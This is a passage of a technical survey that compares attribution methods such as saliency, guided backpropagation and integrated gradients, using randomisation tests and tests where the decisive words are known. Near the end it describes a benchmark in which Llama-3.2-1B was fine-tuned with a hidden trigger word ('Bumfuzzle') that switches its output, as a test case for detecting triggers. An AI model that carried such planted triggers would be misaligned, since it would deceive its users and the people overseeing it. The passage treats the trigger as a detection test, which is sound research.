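Zheng and colleagues similarly defend the maps as displays of the input information that a network uses, rather than scores of importance. They fed guided maps back into a classifier of small photographs, as if the maps were images. Sometimes the decision stayed close to the original, and sometimes it changed sharply. The network was more often right when the decision stayed close, so the maps may help to identify doubtful predictions. But a map that resembles its input will often lead to the same decision, so the test does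 not show that the highest-scoring parts decided the outcome.

### Why later layers can stop mattering

A related result applies to methods that pass back only non-negative shares of a score. At each layer, such a method multiplies the backward signal by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) proved in *When Explanations Lie* that, apart from some special cases, a long product of such matrices approaches rank one. A rank-one matrix sends every vector to the same line, so the signal from the output can change the strength of the map but not its pattern.

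The columns of a matrix product show how this happens. Suppose each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with columns (2, 1) and (1, 2), and the signal starts as (1, 0) for class A and (0, 1) for class B.

| Layers passed | Signal for class A | Signal for class B | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.800 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

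Each new signal is a mixture of the matrix's columns with non-negative weights, so it lies between them, and the range of possible directions narrows at every layer. Negative entries can prevent this. For example, if the columns are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), two signals that start at right angles stay at right angles however many times the matrix acts on them.

The backward pass starts with the layers nearest the output, and each layer that follows shrinks the differences they made. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16, all signals pointed in the same direction after seven multiplications, within ordinary floating-point precision. Signals converge more slowly through convolutional layers than through dense ones.

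The theorem covers deep Taylor decomposition, excitation backpropagation and one variant of LRP, which all use the same non-negative rule. For one image, the LRP variant produced practically indistinguishable maps for the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

The proof by Sixt and colleagues does not cover guided backpropagation, because the method keeps the negative weights in each layer and removes negative signals with a ReLU, which is not a fixed matrix. They call this a different failure and rely on earlier theory to explain it, but their measurements found the same symptom. When they replaced the backward signal at a late layer with random vectors, the resulting signals nearer the input reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 for guided backpropagation, DeconvNet and most of the other modified methods.

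Plain gradients avoid this convergence because their matrices contain entries of both signs. Gradient times input avoids it for the same reason, as does the basic form of LRP, which equals gradient times input in many ReLU networks. Of the methods they classed as modified backpropagation, only DeepLIFT avoided it. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each influence the other, and when they removed that influence, it converged too. Avoiding convergence means only that later layers can still affect the map, which is necessary for a method to be faithful but not sufficient.

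Zheng and colleagues dispute that convergence to rank one explains guided backpropagation. They argue that if it did, no change to the top layers would affect the map. Random replacement weights left the maps of VGG-16 largely intact, but setting most of the weights to zero, keeping only 0.25% of the inputs in the dense layers, removed much of the maps' content. They attribute the difference to averaging, which recovers the input and still works with random weights but not with only a handful of nonzero ones. Deleting nearly all of a layer is a drastic change, but the result suggests that averaging explains guided backpropagation better than convergence to rank one does.

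### Multiplying the guided signal by the input

In theory, multiplying the guided map by the input, as gradient times input does, should not make it more specific. If the guided signal is approximately a positive multiple of the input x, the product is approximately a positive multiple of x² at every entry, so all the scores are positive and still contain no information about the class.

Rectified Gradient follows the guided rule when its threshold is zero, but it also multiplies the final signal by the input and sets negative products to zero. To counter image recovery, Kim and colleagues raise the threshold separately for each layer so that only the top few percent of units pass on a signal. On photographs, thresholds between the 20th and 80th percentiles gave maps much like guided backpropagation times input, probably because most units were inactive and the threshold stayed near zero.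 Above the 80th percentile the maps narrowed to the object, and above the 95th they narrowed to details such as the spots on a butterfly's wing.

The Rectified Gradient paper claims that the image-recovery theorem does not apply to its method, because the product of activation and signal does not follow a normal distribution and because the threshold varies between layers. In the paper's tests, altering images to fool the classifier also visibly changed the method's maps, although in some cases neither these maps nor those of other methods changed much.

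In a further test, the same random patch was added to the corner of every training image, so it could not help with classification. Saliency and guided backpropagation gave the patch more weight than Rectified Gradient and DeepLIFT, which gave it little.

Later work casts doubt on Rectified Gradient as a remedy. Sixt and colleagues tested it at the recommended setting, the 98th percentile, and found that it also converged and ignored later layers. The claim that it avoids the recovery problem relied on a normal distribution, but Zheng and colleagues extended the recovery theorem to cover it without that assumption. *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) shows that the final multiplication by the input causes a separate problem. Dark parts of an image have pixel values close to zero, so they get low scores even when they are relevant to the class. Leaving out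 the multiplication removes this bias.

### What carries over to text

All these experiments used images, so their relevance to text has to come from the proofs. A convolutional text classifier slides its filters over the embeddings of neighbouring words, much as an image classifier slides them over pixels. If such a network is random and wide enough, guided backpropagation should return vectors that point along the embeddings. The L2 norms of these vectors might then follow the lengths of the embeddings, whichever class is being explained. This is an inference from the theorem, not a measured result.

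The proof also shows that the link with length is looser than it first appears. Each patch enters the sum scaled to length 1, and the step from there to the whole image assumes patches of equal length. Word embeddings can differ widely in length. Without that assumption, a token's vector is its embedding multiplied by the sum of 1/‖y‖ over the patches y that contain it. For the film review "never a dull moment", the L2 scores would approach these values, apart from a common factor:

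| Token | Embedding length | Score with one-word filters | Score with two-word filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| a | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| dull | 3.61 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| moment | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.08 |

With one-word filters, every word gets the same score. With two-word filters, the score depends on the length of a word's vector relative to its neighbours' vectors. "Dull" scores twice as high as "never" mainly because it lies in two patches, while "never", as the first word, lies in only one. A random network would produce the second heat-map for either verdict, even though the map looks sensible because it highlights "dull" and "never".

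Many text classifiers add a pooling step that keeps only each filter's strongest response in the text. Longer embeddings tend to produce the strongest responses, so embedding length would matter more directly in these classifiers.

The number of filters is another obstacle. The classifier in *Learning Explanations from Language Data* (2018), trained on Amazon reviews, had 150 filters, each covering two words. If its embeddings had 300 entries, each filter would have 600 weights, and the estimate p/ε² would give 60,000 filters for an error of 0.1. That is an upper bound, and people can recognise a noisy picture long before the error is that small. But a text heat-map has only one number per word, so readers can't see through the noise in the same way. With too few filters, noise would add a similar amount to every word's L2 score and hide differences in embedding length.

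The recovery result can fail completely in transformers. BERT's first layer normalisation makes the gradient almost exactly perpendicular to each token's summed embedding. It does the same to a guided signal, because the guided rule only changes how the signal passes back through the ReLUs in later layers. Guided backpropagation therefore could not return the summed embeddings, even in a version of BERT built with ReLU instead of GELU. It could still be insensitive to the class, but the recovery theorem would not explain why.

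Guided backpropagation can also remain sensitive to the class in a small network. In the film classifier, the guided vector for "a dull moment" is (0.33, 0.33) when we explain the positive logit and (−0.67, 0.67) when we explain the negative one. These vectors are at right angles because each class depends on a different hidden unit and there are too few units for their contributions to average out. The method's insensitivity to the class therefore arises when many active units combine to give nearly the same vector for every class, not from the method's definition.

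Checking whether this happens in a particular text model takes only one more backward pass, to compute the guided vectors for a second class and compare their directions with those for the first. The comparison has to use the signed vectors rather than their norms. In a two-class model whose logits are negatives of each other, the plain gradients for the two classes are also negatives of each other, so their L2 norms are identical for every word. Identical heat-maps from such a model would therefore not be evidence against saliency. A model with three or more classes gives a clearer test.

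## Randomisation tests

In theory, a guided backpropagation map can look much the same whether or not the network has learned anything. Randomisation tests check this by experiment, and they work for any attribution method. The experimenter destroys what the network has learned and sees whether the scores change, as they should if they explain what it learned.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two such tests for image classifiers. They liken a method that fails these tests to an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a photograph without using any network. Its outline of a bird might pass for an explanation of the label "bird", but it would be the same for every classifier.

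### Random weights and shuffled labels

In the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of the last layer with random numbers, then those of the layer before it, and so on until the whole network was random. At each stage they compared the resulting map with the original. In a variant, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

In the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network on them until it got more than 95% right. Shuffled labels have no connection with the images, so the network can only memorise them, and it does no better than chance on new images. The researchers then compared this network's maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

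They ran the weight test on Inception v3, a classifier of ImageNet photographs, in 17 stages. They also ran both tests on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Four measures of similarity supplemented their own visual impressions:

- the rank correlation of the scores, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated
- the same correlation after dropping the signs
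- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and structure
- the correlation between summaries of the edge directions in each part of the two maps

To calibrate the measures, they compared saliency maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four averages were within 0.002 of zero.

| Test | Saliency | Gradient times input | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
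| Random weights | Map changes | Outline of the object remains, but signs change | Almost no change |
| Shuffled labels | Map changes substantially | Outline remains, but signs change | Some change, but most of the digit still scores positive |

For gradient times input, the result of the weight randomisation test depended on the similarity measure. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers of Inception were randomised. The rank correlation of absolute values, the SSIM and the edge measure all stayed higher, and the bird from one photograph was still recognisable in the saliency map after several stages of randomisation.

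Adebayo and colleagues used guided backpropagation to compute two maps for a skeletal X-ray, one from a network trained on such images to estimate a child's age and the other from the same architecture with entirely random weights. The maps were virtually indistinguishable.

Saliency can also trace the edges in an image when the network is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter over an image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units. In a uniform area, the pattern of active units is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, and so does the gradient, even if the filter is random.

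### Why multiplying by the input preserves the picture

Gradient times input keeps the outline because half of the product never changes. Randomising the weights alters the gradient but not the input, which Nielsen and colleagues describe as a filter that does not depend on the model. A small example with four inputs shows the effect:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
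| Input value | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient, trained weights | 1 | −1.2 | 2 | −3 |
| Gradient, random weights | 1.2 | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Gradient times input, trained | 9 | −6 | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, random | 10.8 | 10 | −0.5 | 0 |

When ranked by absolute value, the two sets of gradients have a correlation of 0. The products of gradient and input have a correlation of 1, because the large inputs dominate both sets. If the products keep their signs, the correlation is only 0.2.

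Adebayo and colleagues ran a version of this experiment without a network. They multiplied ImageNet photographs by two different sets of random numbers and compared the products. The input dominated the products, which stayed similar even when the random numbers changed drastically. They conclude that gradient times input could mostly return the input whenever the gradient looks like noise.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without multiplying by the input, while randomising the network's layers. The SSIM was almost twice as high with the multiplication. Without it, the maps looked random from the third layer onwards.

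### Does guided backpropagation ignore the weights?

Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, could not reproduce the result for guided backpropagation. They were comparing ordinary image classifiers with robust ones, trained to resist small malicious changes to the image. The comparison only made sense if the maps depended on the weights, so they computed maps for random, ordinary and robust versions of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. By eye, the guided backpropagation maps of the three versions were very different.

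The maps also revealed a real difference between the networks. Those of the ordinary ResNet-50 showed fine textures, such as a dog's hair, while those of the robust one did not. Itazuri and colleagues checked this difference on photographs whose textures they had replaced. The robust network classified 11.1% of these correctly and the ordinary one 6.9%, although the ordinary one did better on unaltered photographs (75.8% against 71.5%). Itazuri and colleagues accept that guided backpropagation does not distinguish between classes, but they did not need it to.

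The results disagree partly because the experiments changed different layers. Nie and colleagues found that the trained convolutional layers shape a guided backpropagation map, while the dense layers near the output hardly affect it. Randomising from the output down leaves the early convolutional layers trained until the last stages, whereas the networks of Itazuri and colleagues differed in every layer. This does not explain the X-ray result, where every weight was random. The two groups also used different architectures and images, and either could explain the remaining disagreement.

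Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, blame the choice of task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a map of a random network may highlight it, and a faithful map of a trained network should highlight it too. The two maps then look alike even if the attribution method works correctly. Most ImageNet photographs also have one centred object that determines the label.

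They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore part of the picture. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the object from the first of two groups. They trained a ResNet-18 on these pairs to an accuracy of about 77%. Its saliency and guided backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso, while the maps of a random network highlighted both photographs. In another task, they added shapes to handwritten digits and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both methods highlighted whichever object the network had to identify.

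These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation maps never depend on what a network has learned. They are weaker evidence that the maps are faithful, because Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and the tasks were easy to solve by suppressing a whole object. They also do not show that the method works on ordinary photographs. If trained and random networks give the same map for a photograph, the map cannot show what training changed, whatever the reason for the match.

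Yona and Greenfeld conclude more generally that the test may be too weak to choose between the two methods, since both pass when the task is suitable.

### When the comparison misleads

Noisy methods do better on the similarity measures, because two unrelated noise maps have a similarity near zero. Saliency maps are noisy, so part of their advantage over guided backpropagation may come from noise rather than from a closer connection to the network's decision.

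Randomising from the output down can also make a correct method look insensitive. In the film classifier, unit A is the only active hidden unit for "never a dull moment", and its weight to the positive logit is 1. Suppose a random draw changes that weight to −2. The gradient times input scores then change as follows:

| Token | Original score | Score with a random output weight |
|---|---|---|
| never | 1.00 | −2.00 |
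| a | 0.15 | −0.30 |
| dull | 0.95 | −1.90 |
| moment | 0.10 | −0.20 |

The new scores are right, even though their rank correlation with the old ones, ignoring signs, is exactly 1, which looks like a complete failure. All four words still reach the output only through unit A, and in the same proportions as before.

Real networks have many active units, and new output weights mix them differently, so the effect is less extreme. But the trained lower layers still limit what can change. If their output doesn't depend on a word, that word's score should stay at zero whatever the upper layers do. We should therefore expect a moderate resemblance after the first few stages, and a fully random network gives a cleaner comparison.

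The original test also has no threshold for passing. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, point out that Adebayo and colleagues never state whether gradient times input passes. Sriram and Conati propose counting a map as changed if its SSIM with the original is below 0.99, and average 1 − SSIM over all layers and images to give each method one score.

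Sriram and Conati took the limit of 0.99 from research on how people rate image quality, where an SSIM between 0.95 and 0.99 still counts as good similarity. A method could therefore pass even if its maps looked almost the same after randomisation. They intend the rule to detect a minimal amount of change and suggest some uses may need a stricter one.

Two findings from the original tests hold despite these objections. On ordinary images, guided backpropagation depends weakly or not at all on the upper layers, which Nie and colleagues and Sixt and colleagues confirmed by other means. For gradient times input, a recognisable outline is not evidence of anything the network learned, because the input alone can produce it.

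### Random weights in text classifiers

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also ran the weight test on text. They fine-tuned BERT to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences, then randomised its weights from the classification layer down through the encoder, the stack of transformer blocks. They used integrated gradients, again with and without multiplying by the input.

The median cosine similarity between the original and new scores was close to zero, with or without multiplying by the input. Kokhlikyan and colleagues say this multiplication matters less for text than for images because the entries of an embedding do not form a picture, and because positive and negative products can cancel when they are added up for each token.

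This explanation holds for signed scores but may not hold for their sizes. If the gradient entries are independent random numbers with an average of zero, a token's dot product also averages zero, but its typical size is proportional to the length of the token's embedding. In the film review, the embedding of "never" is about 14 times as long as the embedding of "moment", so its score would typically be about 14 times as large, with a random sign. A heat-map that drops the signs could therefore look similar for many random networks, and cosine similarity between signed scores would not detect that similarity.

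Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, tested saliency itself. They used four encoders from the BERT family: BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each. Four datasets gave them 16 combinations:

- financial headlines, with three sentiment classes
- single sentences from film reviews
- full film reviews
- short biographies, with 28 professions to choose from

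Each encoder had a classification head with two dense layers and a ReLU between them. The experiment compared the trained classifier with two others. One had the same training but started with different random weights in the head. The other, called "untrained" in the paper, was the trained classifier with the weights in its head replaced by random ones. The encoder kept its weights, so the change was much smaller than in the test by Kokhlikyan and colleagues.

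For each text, they took each classifier's top quarter of tokens and computed the Jaccard similarity of the two sets, which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. For two random quarters of a long text, it would be about 14%. For saliency, they took the L2 norm of each token's gradient. The table gives averages over the 16 combinations.

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and untrained |
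|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| SHAP | 65% | 29% |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input. SHAP replaces many different groups of tokens with an "unknown" token and estimates each token's effect from the changes in the output, without using gradients.

Saliency scores from a trained classifier were as similar to those from an untrained classifier as to those from another trained one. The trained encoder could explain part of this, since it limits how far the scores can change. It cannot explain all of it, because SHAP scores clearly distinguished the same trained and untrained classifiers. Removing tokens must therefore have affected the trained and untrained classifiers differently, but their saliency scores barely reflected this.

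Signs may account for some of the gap. A random head can turn a word that supported a class into one that counts against it. SHAP scores have a sign, so such a word drops out of the top quarter, whereas the L2 norm ignores sign and gives it the same high score as before. The experiment also removed the signs from integrated gradients, and its two figures are close together as well. The result is therefore evidence against using saliency norms to judge what the classification head learned, but it does not show that the signed gradient lacks this information.

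Zafar and colleagues did not compare gradient times input between classifiers, because it had done badly in a preliminary test. In that test, they replaced tokens with the "unknown" token in order of their scores until the predicted class changed. Averaged over the 16 combinations, they had to replace 48% of the tokens for saliency, 62% for gradient times input and 62% for random scores. Gradient times input was therefore no better than random scores, although Ali and colleagues found it far better than chance on several text datasets. Layer normalisation is one possible cause of the poor result, because it makes the dot products almost zero if the gradient is taken at BERT's summed embeddings.

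They did not test guided backpropagation. The encoders use GELU, so the usual software would have applied the guided rule only at the single ReLU in the classification head.

### Different random starts

Comparing two trained classifiers is itself a test. The classifiers predicted the same class for 88% to 98% of the texts, and Zafar and colleagues used only those texts. They expected the scores to match as well, but some were far apart, such as those for a sentence praising a film as "a deftly wrought suspense yarn", which both classifiers labelled positive.

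For one classifier, the top tokens by saliency were "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie". For the other, they were "heart", "def", "##tly", "suspense", "at" and "yarn", where "def" and "##tly" are pieces of "deftly". Only "at" and "yarn" are in both lists.

Zafar and colleagues count such differences as a failure of the attribution methods, because they hold that two models that compute the same function should get the same explanation. But saliency always meets this requirement, because a gradient depends only on the function. If the scores differ, the functions must differ too. The classifiers chose the same class for this sentence but could still respond differently to small changes in it, so each list could accurately describe its own classifier. Consistent with this reading, Zafar and colleagues suggest that the differences arise because a text often contains several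 pieces of evidence for the same class.

Guided backpropagation can give different results for two forms of the same function. For example, f(x) = −x can also be written as ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x), and at x = 3 the gradient is −1 in both forms. Guided backpropagation also gives −1 for the first form, which has no ReLU. It gives 0 for the second because the only active ReLU receives a negative gradient, which the method sets to zero.

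Whichever explanation is right, the disagreement is a reason not to read a heat-map as a fact about the text. Retraining a classifier from a new random initialisation may change which words are highlighted without changing the prediction.

*More Than Words* (2021) repeats both tests using SHAP and integrated gradients, scoring whole sentences as well as tokens. In 10 of 12 cases with SHAP, the top sentences of trained and untrained classifiers overlapped less than their top tokens did. For BERT on film reviews, the top-scoring quarters of sentences often had none in common.

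Chance could produce much of this apparent advantage for sentences. In a review of eight sentences, the top quarter is two sentences, and two random pairs have no sentence in common 54% of the time. Unrelated scores would therefore typically give an overlap of zero, compared with about 14% for tokens in a long text.

### What a pass or a fail proves

Failing a randomisation test shows that the scores are largely independent of whatever the experimenter randomised, for the inputs tested and the similarity measure used. For example, a map that stays the same after the classification head is randomised cannot show what the head learned, although it may still show which patterns the lower layers detect. To test a claim about the whole network, the experimenter has to randomise all of it.

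Passing a randomisation test proves much less than failing one. A method could use a network's weights to seed a random number generator and give each word the next number as its score. These scores would change completely whenever a weight changed, so the method would pass every randomisation test, but the scores would have nothing to do with how the network processes the text.

Passing a randomisation test shows that the maps depend on the model's weights, but not that they highlight the right regions. Some researchers still treat a pass as proof that the maps are correct. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the layer-by-layer test to a new image model, finds a low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Checking that conclusion requires inputs where the experimenter knows which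 parts decide the output.

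## Tests in which the decisive words are known

To test whether attribution scores are highest for the words that decide a model's output, researchers need to know those words in advance. They can write a rule that links certain tokens to the correct output, train a model until it follows the rule, and check whether those tokens get the highest scores.

These tests assume that the model follows the intended rule. Suppose a researcher adds a made-up word to every positive review in the training data, but the model learns to classify by ordinary words of praise. A faithful heat map would then give the made-up word a low score, and the researcher would wrongly count this against the attribution method.

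### Planting a shortcut

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) starts from a film-review sentence classified by BERT. The L2 norm of the gradient gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, and gradient times input gave it the lowest. A developer who suspected that the model linked that name with a verdict would not know which method to trust.

To find out which methods reveal such links, they mixed synthetic examples into real datasets. Each synthetic example is a real text with special tokens inserted at random positions and a label that depends only on those tokens. They used three kinds of shortcut:

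- Single token: #0 means class 0, and #1 means class 1.
- Token in context: #0 or #1 determines the label, but only if a further special token is also present.
- Ordered pair: #0 and #1 both appear, and whichever comes first determines the label.

With the single-token shortcut, for example, "never a #0 dull moment" would be labelled negative, whatever the review means. For shortcuts that need two tokens, they also inserted one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so a model that reacted to one token alone would make mistakes in training.

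They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, every model classified at least 99.7% correctly. A model trained only on the original data should do no better than chance on these texts, which would show that the ordinary words do not predict the label.

The datasets were film-review sentences averaging 20 tokens (SST-2), full film reviews about ten times as long (IMDB), and Wikipedia comments, of which 9% were toxic. Bastings and colleagues trained a BERT classifier and a bidirectional LSTM for each combination of dataset and shortcut. Their main measure is precision, the share of the planted tokens that a method ranks in the top place for a single-token shortcut, or in the top two for the others. Random scores reached a precision of at most 0.10.

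| Texts and shortcut | BERT, saliency (L2 norm) | BERT, saliency (signed mean) | BERT, gradient times input | LSTM, saliency (L2 norm) | LSTM, saliency (signed mean) | LSTM, gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| SST-2, token in context | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| SST-2, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.92 |
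| IMDB, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| IMDB, token in context | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| IMDB, ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| Toxicity, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Toxicity, token in context | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Toxicity, ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

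On BERT, saliency found nearly every planted token with either the L2 norm or the mean of absolute values, but fewer than half with the signed mean of the same gradient. The choice of aggregation alone can therefore move saliency from among the best methods to among the worst. Bastings and colleagues use this to explain why Pezeshkpour and colleagues, who used the signed mean, recovered only 12% to 13% of single-token shortcuts in SST-2.

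On the LSTM, gradient times input found the single token every time and usually did better than saliency on pairs. Saliency's precision was close to 0.5 on all the pairs, the same as if it had always found exactly one of the two tokens.

The L2 norm on BERT also beat or roughly matched LIME, whose precision in its best setting ranged from 0.59 to 1.00. LIME is much slower because it masks random groups of tokens in thousands of copies of a text and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs.

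Bastings and colleagues suggest that the gradient works better on BERT than on the LSTM because BERT's residual connections make its gradient less noisy. They did not test this idea, and it cannot explain why gradient times input fails on BERT, since that method uses the same gradient.

### A large score with the wrong sign

Their second measure, the mean rank, suggests what went wrong. It is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the planted tokens. For single-token shortcuts, we can compare the mean rank of gradient times input on BERT with what two simple patterns would produce. Whenever the planted token does not come first, it lands at a random position in one pattern and comes last in the other.

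| Dataset | Share ranked first | Mean rank if misses fall at random | Mean rank if misses come last | Reported mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.29 | 8 | 15 | 17 |
| IMDB | 0.59 | 50 | 99 | 106 |
| Toxicity | 0.41 | 17 | 32 | 33 |

The two middle columns are estimates based on text lengths inferred from the mean ranks of random scores on the LSTM. BERT probably splits the texts into slightly more tokens, which would explain why the reported ranks are a little higher than the estimates.

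The reported ranks fit the second pattern far better. When gradient times input missed the planted token, it apparently gave that token one of the most negative scores in the text. Because the size of the score was informative even though its sign was unreliable, ranking tokens by the absolute value of the dot product might have worked much better. Bastings and colleagues tested only the signed version.

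BERT's first layer normalisation could cause this, because it makes the dot product almost zero when computed with the summed embeddings. With the word embeddings alone, the sign of the dot product is partly arbitrary for the same reason.

The results for integrated gradients also suggest that using zero as the reference lowers precision. With that reference, integrated gradients matched gradient times input's precision on BERT on all nine tasks. With the embedding of BERT's mask token as the reference, its precision rose on seven tasks and stayed the same on the other two. On the IMDB single-token task, it rose from 0.59 to 0.99.

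The signs of the scores also caused problems on the LSTM. For the token-in-context shortcut in IMDB, gradient times input had a mean rank of 212, worse than the 161 for random scores. One of the two planted tokens must often have ranked near the bottom, even though the label depended on both.

### Sums with known contributions

Planted tokens show which words should rank highest, but not how large their scores should be. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, used arithmetic to get exact values. They trained LSTMs to find two numbers in a sequence and add or subtract them. Each position holds a vector with two entries. The two relevant numbers appear in the first entry at their positions, and irrelevant numbers appear in the second entry at all other positions.

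If the relevant numbers are 0.6 and 0.8, the correct sum is 1.4, the two numbers contribute 0.6 and 0.8, and every other position contributes nothing. For subtraction, the second number contributes −0.8. Each network had only one hidden unit and no output bias, and its predictions were almost exact. Arras and colleagues trained 50 networks per task and tested each on 2,500 sequences.

| Task and method | Correlation of score with first number | Correlation of score with second number | Share of total score at the two relevant positions |
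|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, gradient times input | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.7% |
| Addition, occlusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.8% |
| Subtraction, gradient times input | 0.98 | −0.99 | 98.3% |
| Subtraction, occlusion | 0.99 | −0.69 | 25.4% |

Gradient times input passed both tests. Occlusion failed on subtraction, probably because every training example contained two relevant numbers and the networks behaved unpredictably when one was missing. This is evidence against always treating the effect of removing a word as the true measure of its importance.

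Arras and colleagues left saliency out of the results because it performed poorly. Its poor performance is due to the task. In a sum, the output changes at the same rate whether a number is large or small, so an accurate gradient contains no information about the number's size.

Gradient times input succeeded partly because the task was so simple. Arras and colleagues also ran a deletion test on a larger LSTM that sorted film-review sentences into five classes. They scaled the results so that removing random words scores 0 and removing words chosen by occlusion scores 100. Gradient times input scored 66 and saliency 35, while their preferred form of LRP scored 97. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019) reports that even LRP's arithmetic results get worse when the LSTM has more memory cells.

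### Networks built by hand

Another way to know how a network works is to choose its weights instead of training it. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built small networks that each perform one operation, such as adding weighted inputs or letting one input cancel another. They also trained ordinary ReLU networks on the same tasks. The inputs are columns of numbers instead of words, but the operations resemble ways words combine in a sentence.

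The table gives the mean squared error between each method's scores and the answer key, so lower is better.

| Operation | Gradient times input, hand-built | Integrated gradients, hand-built | Gradient times input, trained | Integrated gradients, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| One input cancels another | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.108 | 0.060 |
| One input changes another's weight | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.124 | 0.084 |
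| A value of zero has meaning | 11.899 | 0.000 | 0.953 | 0.345 |
| Logical AND | 0.094 | 0.000 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| Logical OR | 3.287 | 0.000 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

Cancellation is the operation most relevant to text because it resembles negation. In the hand-built network, the cancelling input switches off a ReLU, so both that input and the one it cancels get a score of zero. The trained networks had smaller errors because, according to Lee and colleagues, training spreads the cancellation over many units that do not all switch off together.

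The hand-built networks can also exaggerate a weakness. For logical OR, the error of gradient times input was about 50 times as large on the hand-built network as on the trained one. A hand-built network can show that a failure is possible, but a trained one better indicates how serious it is in practice.

An answer key also depends on how it defines a score, which causes a problem in the "meaningful zero" test. Lee and colleagues want a method to give a non-zero score to an input whose value of zero matters, such as a heart rate of 0. But their answer key defines an input's score as the change in output when that input is set to zero, so an input that is already zero gets a score of zero. Gradient times input gives it the same score, so the method's large error must come from the other inputs, where the local gradient fails to predict the effect of setting the value to zero.

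Their benchmark includes one text test, in which they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contained the word "Bumfuzzle". They did not run saliency, gradient times input or guided backpropagation on this test. On the version of the model that responded most reliably, removing tokens one at a time scored 1.00 for identifying the trigger, and integrated gradients scored 0.04.

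### Documents spliced from several classes

Planted tokens and hand-built networks are artificial. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) wanted to test on natural language without relying on human annotators, because people and models may attend to different words. In a collection of newsgroup posts, for example, 11 of the 13 appearances of the surname "Kolstad" were in posts about electronics. A model could well learn to associate the name with that topic, but a person asked to mark relevant words did not mark it.

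For their first test, they shuffled sentences from many documents and joined them in groups of ten. They did this with posts on 20 newsgroup topics and, separately, with positive and negative Yelp reviews. A network then classified each hybrid document. If it chose "electronics", the highest-scoring word should come from a sentence from a post in the electronics newsgroup.

In the second test, on verb agreement, a network read a Wikipedia sentence up to the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. In "the link provided by the editor above", the subject, "link", should score highest.

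They tested recurrent networks (LSTMs and GRUs, a simpler gated design), faster variants called quasi-recurrent networks, and a convolutional network. The table shows the share of texts in which the highest-scoring word was a correct one. Saliency is the L2 norm of the logit's gradient. The agreement figures cover only correct predictions.

| Network | Newsgroups, saliency | Newsgroups, gradient times input | Reviews, saliency | Reviews, gradient times input | Agreement, saliency | Agreement, gradient times input |
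|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Quasi-GRU | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| LSTM | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
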